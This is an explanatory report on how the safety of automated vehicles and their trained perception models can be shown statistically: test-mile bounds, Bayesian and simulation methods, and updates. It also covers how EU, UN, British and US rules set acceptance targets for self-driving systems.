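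In the best-known calculation for cars, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded in *Driving to Safety* that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Their most quoted figure, given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a developer needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/p rule. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

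Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly that distance. But most of those miles came from a public taxi service, and the software changed along the way. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini on a safety engineering mailing list. He considers the RAND conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, and adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

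### Test images and random samples

The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets almost never are. People usually assemble them from internet searches or by going out with a camera, so sunny, well-framed pictures are likelier to get in. Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the mean squared error of a measured accuracy:

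MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images the model could be given, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is the variance of the model's results, which is at most 1/4. The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, and the error shrinks as n grows. If the developer knows nothing about ρ, the formula guarantees only that the mean squared error is no more than about σ², however many images there are.

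In Goldman and Tsotsos's example, even a test set containing half of all possible images would be no better than a random sample of 100 if the squared correlation, ρ², averaged 0.01. They infer that a developer with 10²⁰ possible images would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points. This inference goes too far because, by their own bound, the correlation for a billion images out of 10²⁰ cannot exceed about three in a million. A figure based on a ρ of 0.1 therefore does not apply to real test sets.

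In the worst case, a test set could consist entirely of images that the model happens to get right, but a milder bias shows the practical problem better. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of the images it will meet, and those images are half as likely as the others to end up in the test set. With a million test images, the developer would report an error rate of 1.01% with a margin of only 0.02 points, although the true rate is about twice as high. If the developer has good grounds to think the bias is no worse than that, requiring the measured error rate to be below half the limit would cover it.

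Random sampling is also possible for some uses. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If little changes, those images are a fair sample of the next year's at that hospital, but not of images at other hospitals. A taxi company can likewise draw frames at random from everything its cameras record. For other uses, Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions. This can reveal that a ship detector is responding to water rather than ships, but it does not produce a failure rate to compare with a target.

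### Evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system's reliability before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines such prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could honestly give. Conservative Bayesian inference can work from a partial statement of belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini et al., 2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³ and has no further opinion. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

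Take an engineer who has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and who wants to show that it is at most a larger value p. The worst prior puts all the favourable belief at exactly ε and all the rest just above p, where a bad component is hardest to expose. After n trials without a failure, the engineer's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a limit of p = 10⁻³ and a prior belief about ε = 10⁻⁴, the numbers are as follows.

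| Prior confidence that the component is ten times better than the limit | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the engineer needs more trials than under the ordinary rule, because the calculation assumes the worst prior consistent with that confidence. An engineer with high prior confidence needs very few trials, so the debate is then about the grounds for that confidence. The confidence must also concern a failure rate lower than the limit. If the engineer is 80% confident only that the rate is below 10⁻³, the worst prior puts all the probability at 10⁻³ or just above it, and failure-free testing cannot distinguish the two.

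*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2021) reports that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test miles required for a car to a feasible number. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and few companies know whether ten of their systems met a very strict limit.

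Engineers can sometimes argue that a small conventional program has no faults, which would be very strong prior evidence that it is reliable. This is much harder to argue for a trained model, because its developers usually expect it to be wrong on some inputs.

Confidence is harder to gain with this method when the trials may depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor without enough prior confidence should not test at all, because even good results would eventually lower their confidence. In some scenarios, a perfect record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible reason is that a perfect record could mean either that the software is reliable or that the tests were so alike that they amounted to one. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

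### Splitting a failure into parts

If an accident requires two detectors to fail together, the developer can test each one separately. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 10⁻³ on each detector's failure rate. Multiplying the two limits gives 10⁻⁶, which would take about 3 million trials to support by testing the detectors together. The multiplication is valid only if the detectors fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, because it would take as much testing as the developer hoped to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

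Developers can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step under the conditions that the previous step creates. Suppose the target is that a car hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at most once in 10 million hours. Someone steps out once every 100 hours, the detector misses one in 1,000 of these people, and the emergency brake fails in one in 100 of those misses. The collision rate is then 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the target.

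To check the brake, the developer needs about 300 genuine misses by the detector in which the brake worked. At one miss per 1,000 pedestrians, that requires 300,000 pedestrians. Encountering that many on ordinary roads would take 30 million hours, which is no faster than testing the whole car. The method saves time only if the developer can stage the dangerous situation on a track or in a simulator, or can switch off the detector and assume that the brake then behaves as it would after a genuine miss.

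### Simulating rare situations

A simulator can produce rare situations far more often than they occur in real use, and the developer can correct for this by weighting each result. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulation, a failure in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

For example, low sun might affect one airport approach in 1,000. A developer simulates 10,000 approaches, half of them with low sun, and the detector fails on 50 of the low-sun approaches and none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁵. To see 50 failures with low sun at its real frequency, the developer would have to simulate about 5 million approaches.

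The estimate is ten times too low if low sun is really ten times as common as assumed. It also leaves out any cause of failure the simulator does not reproduce, such as a dirty lens or a sign with a new kind of coating.

Dong and colleagues use a related technique called multilevel splitting to find rare errors. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. If each step takes 1,000 simulations, the estimate takes 6,000, whereas ordinary random simulation would need several million runs to produce the event a few times.

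Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was correct. If that program wrongly accepts one failure in ten, the true failure rate is about 11% higher than the measured one. But if it always accepts one kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

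### Learning from use after release

Companies collect most of their operating hours after release, when customers use the product. A thousand vehicles running ten hours a day would take about eight years to accumulate 30 million hours, while 100,000 vehicles would take a month.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a gradual approach called confidence bootstrapping. The developer starts with a small release and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited further period. As safe operation accumulates, the bound rises and the developer can expand the release.

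The even-odds rule from 1993 suggests roughly how the stages might work. After t₀ failure-free hours, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). By this rule, a fleet with 10 million failure-free hours has a 91% chance of surviving the next million, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 10 million. The period covered by each decision should therefore be short compared with the record so far.

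This approach exposes the public to a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. Pedestrians near the first cars bear more of that risk than those who encounter the cars years later, but they benefit no more. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems might enter service under a less strict target, as long as people openly treat this as a social and political decision about risk and do not stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

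### Assessing a classifier region by region

Dong and colleagues propose a method meant to get more information out of a limited test set. Their "reliability assessment model" estimates the probability that a classifier is wrong on a random input from actual use. They demonstrate its four steps on an artificial problem in which a model has to classify points in a square.

1. Divide the input space into small cells. In the data, the closest two points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so the researchers use cells 0.004 wide and assume that everything in a cell has the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
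2. Estimate the operational profile, the probability that an input falls in each cell. A standard technique called kernel density estimation does this by spreading each recorded data point smoothly over its neighbourhood.
3. Estimate the local error rate by running the model on random points in each cell and counting how often it disagrees with the cell's correct label.
4. Combine the results. The overall failure probability is λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is the error rate within it. The uncertainties carry through to an upper confidence bound.

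The fourth step is the same weighted sum that Pai uses to define a failure probability. The new part is testing around each data point to check whether a model that handles one image correctly also handles slightly different ones.

The results for artificial data give a reason for caution.

| Dataset | Error rate on ordinary test data | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
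| Running example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In all three cases the upper bound is below the ordinary test error, and for the sparse dataset it is almost ten times lower. This is probably because of how the method treats cells that contain no data. It gives each empty cell the label the model predicts most often there, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts it as right. Sparse data leave more empty cells, and the gap is largest for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling is a strong assumption if a model performs very badly in some region, and suggest paying people to label more data.

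Nobody can list every cell for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test only a random selection of regions.

They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. They trained an object detector, YOLOv3, in a large simulated pool and ran missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. They compressed each image from almost 200,000 numbers to eight, and plotted the estimated misclassification probability and its upper bound against the number of regions tested.

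They also trained a second detector on images deliberately disturbed to cause mistakes. On ordinary test images, its mean average precision was 0.854, compared with 0.917 for the first detector, where 1 is perfect. For the docking cage, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.91. The assessment still estimated a lower misclassification probability for the second detector, because its answers changed less when the images changed. Which detector is safer depends on how often such disturbances occur under water. The method assumes that they are spread evenly within each region, which a simulator cannot confirm.

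The vehicle study barely tests the operational profile, because the estimated profile was fairly flat and weighting by it changed little. Dong and colleagues also had no firm target for their estimate. They wanted to use the performance of human divers and remote operators, but recognized that the statistics might not exist and urged the industry to start collecting them. The method is a useful supplement to an ordinary test score, particularly for finding models that are right only by a narrow margin. On the evidence so far, its upper bound should not replace a plain count of failures on random samples from real use.

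### When the model or its surroundings change

A test record covers only one version of the software, so if engineers fix a fault in the 29-millionth hour of a 30-million-hour test, the fixed version has no test record.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where another fix is as likely to make them worse as better. The problem is greater for trained models, because retraining on a few new images can change a model's answers on unrelated ones.

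Frequent software updates limit how low a failure rate a company can demonstrate with its fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive 300 hours a month and the company updates the software monthly, each version collects 300,000 hours. If no failures occur, those hours support an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. To show 10⁻⁷ for each version, the company would need 100,000 cars.

Some evidence can survive a change if the developer compares the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

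P(new model fails) ≤ P(old model fails) + P(answers differ).

If a model and its retrained version agree on 3 million randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they differ on at most one input in a million. In practice they will differ on many more, but people then have to label only the inputs on which they disagree. This works for a component that processes recorded images, but less well for a whole car, because a car that steers differently also receives different inputs. The 2026 article on operational data fidelity describes methods that transfer evidence to a new version by assuming that the change was an improvement, which is often what the developer has to prove.

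A similar bound applies when the surroundings change. If no type of input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. At the level crossing beside the hospital, wheelchair users were 50 times as common as at the rural one, and the detector's miss rate was about 34 times as high. No bound exists for conditions that never occurred in the old data, such as the first snow in a city.

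### Setting the target at what a test can show

Since tests can't confirm that a system meets the strictest limits, a developer or regulator might set the target at a level that tests can support. Similarly, British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not allow designers to claim that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add other protection.

This prevents people from writing 10⁻⁹ in a requirement and then accepting a well-documented development process as proof. It also keeps some measurement where a purely procedural standard would require none. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that numbers are important for showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and warns that a company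 that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

But the length of a feasible test depends on budgets and deadlines, which are unrelated to how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a company can afford only 300,000 hours of testing. It therefore sets the target at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the strictest that such a test can support. The table shows what could happen with a fleet that drives 30 million hours a year.

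| True failure rate per hour | Chance of passing the test | Dangerous failures per year in service |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (acceptable) | 97% | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74% | 30 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 300 |

A car ten times as dangerous as it should be would pass about three times in four. The company could truthfully report that it had met its target, and a competitor with less money for testing could ask for an even looser target.

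A better response is to leave the target at 10⁻⁷ and restrict use until there is enough evidence that the system meets it. Burton expects that for many applications, nobody will be able to make a convincing safety argument unless they narrow the situations in which the system operates or accept that it will sometimes be unavailable. Another option is to limit the hours of use. After 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, so there should be at most one dangerous failure on average in a further 100,000 hours. If there are none, the bound falls to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the next stage can be a third longer. Reaching 30 million hours would take about 16 such stages, with no dangerous failures and no significant change to the software.

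## How targets are set for automated vehicles

A company that wants to sell a driverless shuttle in the EU has to choose its own acceptance criterion and persuade a national authority to accept it. EU law suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but does not require it. The UN rules of June 2026, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and US federal law set no overall figure. Under the UN and British rules, a vehicle should be at least as safe as a careful human driver, so someone still has to convert that standard into crashes or deaths per hour.

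### The manufacturer's choice

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves.

These vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk". The Commission defines this as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Like the French GAMAB rule, this definition compares only overall risk, so one group of road users could still face more risk than before.

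Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criterion and derive its validation targets from it. The manufacturer must take into account, where available, accident data, data on competent and careful human driving, and the state of the art in technology. The figure of 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote, as a value the manufacturer "could" consider.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the rule to manufacturers and authorities. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the footnote is only an example. A manufacturer may instead use deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions, the energy of impacts or even a qualitative criterion. It must still show that its vehicle is at least as safe as comparable services in the same operational design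 domain.

The manufacturer also picks the comparable service. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest taxis for robotaxis, trucks for hub-to-hub transport and ordinary parking for automated valet parking. If no truly comparable data exist, the manufacturer can instead propose expert judgement or another approach to the authority. This is reasonable for a new kind of service, but it also gives the maker of a slow campus shuttle, for example, a reason to argue that no existing service is comparable, and so avoid a demanding comparison.

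### What 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows

The footnote refers to combined accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU but shows no calculation. A rough calculation gives a rate of the same order of magnitude as the indicative figure. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If the EU's roughly 300 million motor vehicles each run for 300 hours a year, the total is 90 billion hours and the rate is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The indicative figure would then be a little under half the present rate, though a different assumption about the hours would change this.

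Ciuffo and colleagues interpret the figure as deaths among all the road users involved in an accident, per hour of vehicle operation. A pedestrian's death therefore counts as much as a passenger's, and a full bus gets the same allowance as an empty van. For a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year, the allowance is

100,000 × 3,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 30 deaths a year.

The table adds two other invented fleets.

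| Fleet | Hours per year | Deaths allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 shuttles, 3,000 hours each | 4.5 million | 0.45 |
| 100,000 robotaxis, 3,000 hours each | 300 million | 30 |
| 10 million cars that park themselves twice a day, three minutes each time | 365 million | 36.5 |

Whether 30 deaths are few or many depends on what the vehicles replace. At the French death rates and assumed speeds used earlier, human drivers would cause nearly 40 deaths in 300 million hours on motorways and about 130 in the same time driving urban buses. To meet the same criterion, automated vehicles would therefore have to cut deaths by about a fifth on motorways and by more than three-quarters on bus routes. The criterion may be far too lenient for cars that park themselves. Drivers looking for a space move at walking pace, and a death rate for all EU roads doesn't show how often they kill someone while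 doing so.

### What the figure leaves out

Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider careful driving and current technology, but the footnote is based on aggregate accident data. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that such data mix careful drivers with everyone else and do not show which crashes modern safety equipment would have prevented. The problem is worst for fatal accidents, because the people involved in them do not represent competent and careful drivers well. Analysts who use fatal accident data should explain how they deal with this, and a manufacturer could set a stricter threshold to compensate.

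The correction could be large. If the invented shares for impaired and distracted drivers used earlier also held for deaths, counting only the other drivers would cut an allowance of 30 deaths to 20. If automatic emergency braking and similar equipment would prevent a quarter of those 20, the allowance would fall to 15. If the true average is nearer 2 × 10⁻⁷, as the rough calculation suggests, a rounded figure of 10⁻⁷ may happen to cover this correction already, but a manufacturer would have to show this for its own service.

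Ciuffo and colleagues also say that manufacturers may take account of the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to raise the acceptance criteria over time. Point 7.1.1 of the regulation sets no timetable for raising them.

### Three accepted methods of proof

Besides meeting the acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must have a certified safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The vehicle must also meet general performance requirements and pass a minimum set of traffic scenarios. The criterion applies to the residual risk, which comes from unavoidable collisions and from unusual situations that no requirement covers. Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate that risk and allow manufacturers to combine them or use others.

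The manufacturer can simulate many variations of each traffic scenario, include realistic sensor errors, and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100 hours, and that one in 200,000 simulated encounters ends in a death. The contribution to the death rate is

1/100 × 1/200,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or half the indicative allowance. If pedestrians really step out once in 40 hours, this one scenario contributes 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and exceeds the whole allowance, although the car's behaviour is the same. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to break crash data down to match a particular operational design domain. Different databases also record severity differently, and the most severe events are scarce. They warn, too, that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions. One reason to agree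 is that the sum leaves out every scenario that nobody thought to simulate.

A manufacturer with a large archive of recorded trips can replay whole trips through each new version of the software and estimate how many collisions it would have had. This avoids much of the guessing about how often situations occur, because the recordings contain them in their natural proportions. The near misses then become new scenarios for simulation. However, the other road users in a recording cannot react to what the new software does. If the software brakes two seconds earlier than the car originally did, the recorded car behind will carry on as before and may appear to drive through the test car. The tester therefore has to simulate how the driver behind would react, and the result depends partly on that model.

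The last method uses only real-world tests. It splits a failure into parts, such as a camera missing an object and a laser scanner missing the same object, so that the manufacturer can test each part against a looser limit. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this where the system's architecture supports "a certain degree of statistical independence". The earlier doubts about independence apply here too, since heavy rain may affect both sensors.

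Ciuffo and colleagues recommend using these estimates alongside qualitative arguments in a wider safety argument. That seems right, because the error in each estimate depends mainly on an assumption that more tests of the same kind do not correct.

### The authority's decision

The manufacturer's application must include its acceptance criterion, a demonstration that the vehicle meets it, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the safety concept, checks that the manufacturer followed the procedures it described, and tests the vehicle on tracks and roads. It can use the manufacturer's estimates to find the scenarios with the highest residual risk and ask for more protection in those scenarios.

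The authority accepts the residual risk when it approves the vehicle. It cannot confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷ with a few weeks of driving, so it mostly judges whether the manufacturer's argument is sound. The regulation requires the authority's assessors to have suitable skills. The manufacturer must open confidential material for inspection but keeps possession of it, so people who live along the route may be unable to examine the evidence themselves.

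An authority can reject an application if it doubts a criterion. But the company proposes the criteria first, and a company that has worked with the data for years will often know more about its vehicle than the officials do. Two national authorities could also accept different criteria for similar shuttles, which the guidance is partly meant to prevent. Member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in their traffic, whatever the approval authority decides about the vehicle type.

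After approval, a manufacturer must notify authorities without delay of a collision that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag or does damage above a set threshold. It has a month to report safety problems that it needs to fix. Once a year, it must show that the vehicles' record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch.

For a small fleet, the number of deaths is nearly useless for that comparison. The 1,500 shuttles in the table should cause 0.45 deaths a year if they exactly meet the indicative figure. If they were five times as dangerous, there would still be about a one in ten chance of a year without a death. Injuries and airbag deployments happen more often and would reveal a problem sooner, if the manufacturer stated in advance how many to expect.

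### The 2026 amendment

The shuttle fleet has 1,500 vehicles because EU rules have so far limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted in March 2026, prepares for that limit to be lifted for automated valet parking. It adds an annex of technical specifications for parking systems and broadens their definition beyond cars that a person can also drive. It also requires manufacturers to extend parts of their safety management to suppliers and other organisations involved in developing or deploying the system.

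The amendment does not change Annex II, so the manufacturer still defines the acceptance criterion and the footnote still includes the figure of 10⁻⁷. For parking, the change of scale makes the choice of criterion more important. At 1,500 cars a year, almost no criterion would lead to a noticeable number of deaths, but with ten million cars, a manufacturer that used the footnote's figure would be treating more than 30 deaths a year in car parks as acceptable.

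### Objections to the EU approach

The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns for safer transport, raised this problem in its comments on the draft regulation. It warned that using decades-old national data on mixed vehicle types to set a criterion for valet parking could make roads less safe, and it wanted manufacturers to use recent data for the service and area concerned. The guidance partly addresses this. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend a threshold specific to each use and ask national authorities to supply more traffic data. But manufacturers are free to ignore the guidance, and the regulation requires such data only "where available".

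ETSC's more basic objection was that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. It acknowledged that authorities would have to approve manufacturers' proposals. In the Commission's defence, one figure for all uses would be too lax for car parks and possibly unachievable on some bus routes, and detailed data for many services do not exist yet. These are good reasons not to set a single EU figure, but they do not rule out a regulator publishing separate figures for buses, taxis, trucks and parking, as the French ministry has started to do with its reference rates.

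ETSC also wanted the criterion to be stricter than the current accident record, to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to tighten over time in line with the EU's aim of eliminating road deaths by 2050. The argument against tightening standards too early applies here, since a vehicle only slightly safer than today's drivers would still save lives. The case for counting serious injuries is stronger. If they are ten times as common as deaths, the fleet of 1,500 shuttles would have 4.5 expected events a year instead of 0.45, and a dangerous fleet could be detected much sooner.

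The last of these objections concerns who collects the evidence. ETSC asked the Commission to make it technically possible for independent bodies to gather raw data directly from vehicles. It cited the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen used software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The regulation lets authorities request the data behind a manufacturer's reports and requires the manufacturer to tell them about any processing it did first. These powers are useful once an authority suspects something, but the authority still relies on the manufacturer's record of what happened.

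### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum whose vehicle rules are used well beyond Europe approved two sets of requirements for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same technical provisions for countries with other systems, such as the United States. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), 12 parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global regulation, and three countries abstained.

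Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework would enter into force in roughly a month, which is too early for this regulation.

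The UN regulation and the global technical regulation on automated driving systems both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must support its claim to meet this standard with a safety management system and a safety case. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the global one. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and must keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go on sale.

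Governments chose this structure over fixed pass marks. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the global regulation by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft does not prescribe "a single, bright-line performance metric". A manufacturer can still put a numerical criterion such as 10⁻⁷ in its safety case, but the manufacturer must justify that number, and the figure in the EU footnote is one of the few official ones it can cite.

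Having no pass mark is an advantage for new technology, because a fixed test that suits one year's cars may not suit the next year's. But two assessors may disagree about the same safety case, with no number to settle the matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, British officials also identified a mismatch within Regulation No. 185 in September 2026: some requirements have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

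### What a careful driver would do

UNECE's experts have written a guidance document to make the rules easier to apply. The forum received a version dated 13 November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. The document explains how to structure a safety case and gives thresholds for reporting serious events, but creates no new obligations.

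UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the amendment, each manufacturer should explain how it defines such a driver and how it allows for national differences. It may use a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour, or a combination of approaches, and the experts do not presume that any of these is better. A manufacturer that uses data on real drivers has to select and interpret the data appropriately.

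UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping uses reference drivers, which are mathematical models of a driver. The tester runs the automated system and a driver model through the same simulated situations, such as a car cutting in or a leading car changing lanes to reveal a stationary one. The system has to do at least as well as the driver model.

Suppose that the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the model driver needs

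16.7 × 1.2 + 16.7² ÷ (2 × 7.5) ≈ 39 metres

to stop. If a stationary car comes into view 45 metres ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid it. At 30 metres the model driver would hit it at about 41 km/h, so the tester can forgive a collision but might reasonably expect the automated vehicle to hit it no faster. A slower reaction time in the model would excuse more collisions. With 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, the stopping distance rises to about 49 metres, and the collision at 45 metres becomes excusable too.

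As with other scenario tests, the result is not a failure rate, partly because the simulator often gives the software the pedestrian's exact position. To relate the result to deaths per hour, the manufacturer also needs to know how often each situation occurs and how often the sensors and the trained model make errors in it.

A description of good behaviour covers things that crash statistics miss. Ciuffo and colleagues give the example of slowing down outside a school because children may run into the road. A vehicle that passes schools at full speed may go years without hitting a child, but a careful driver would still object. However, an assessor who checks only for good habits learns little about how often the vehicle will fail. A safety case that relied on only one type of evidence would be weak, because each addresses a different part of the requirement.

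### Trained models inside the vehicle

The EU rules' acceptance criterion and the UN's comparison with a careful driver apply to the whole driving system. A manufacturer that needs a target for its pedestrian detector still has to derive one, for example with the fault trees described earlier.

Some newer vehicles have no separate pedestrian detector because they use an end-to-end system, in which one trained model does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding when to brake. Japan asked the UN group in October 2026 to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It was concerned that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce an error, and may not find the cause of an accident. Top-down allocation is also largely pointless for end-to-end systems, since there are no parts to divide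 the failure rate among. The model's target is then almost the same as the vehicle's, and the manufacturer can no longer test components against looser limits.

The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers set up a management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, one benefit is that authorities would not need special tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update. This would save much repeated work, but approval would depend more on a company's procedures, and a well-run company can still train a model that makes dangerous mistakes.

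Better monitoring could compensate for some of that. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that warn of danger before anyone is hurt, such as following too closely. Researchers tested them on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision had an AUROC of 0.832. These indicators would produce far more data than deaths do. Before a regulator could use them to check a target such as 10⁻⁷, somebody would have to show that they also predict crashes by automated vehicles, which may crash for different reasons than human drivers do.

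### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. When judging whether it is safe enough, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The minister prepares this statement after consulting industry, road users and road safety groups, and lays it before Parliament.

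The Act sets two aims for the statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Cars that crash less often than the average driver but more often than a careful and competent one could make the roads safer without meeting the first aim. Even if cars matched careful and competent drivers, they could miss the second aim by leading people to travel much further.

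The Act does not require the statement to contain a number. Ministers must still answer to Parliament for the principles, whereas an EU manufacturer proposes its criterion in an application to an authority. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles and to publish yearly reports. If the statement were vague, manufacturers and the officials who assess them would make much of the practical choice. Including figures for particular services would bring it close to what ETSC wanted from the EU.

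### The United States

American manufacturers do not need federal approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A standard for brakes or mirrors does not limit how often a driving system may fail to detect a pedestrian. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 81 of the federal standards to see how they apply to automated vehicles and other new designs, as it explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

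The United States voted for the global technical regulation in June, but the vote did not by itself change American law. In its request for comments on the draft, NHTSA (2026) asked how the government's position could relate to future domestic action. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

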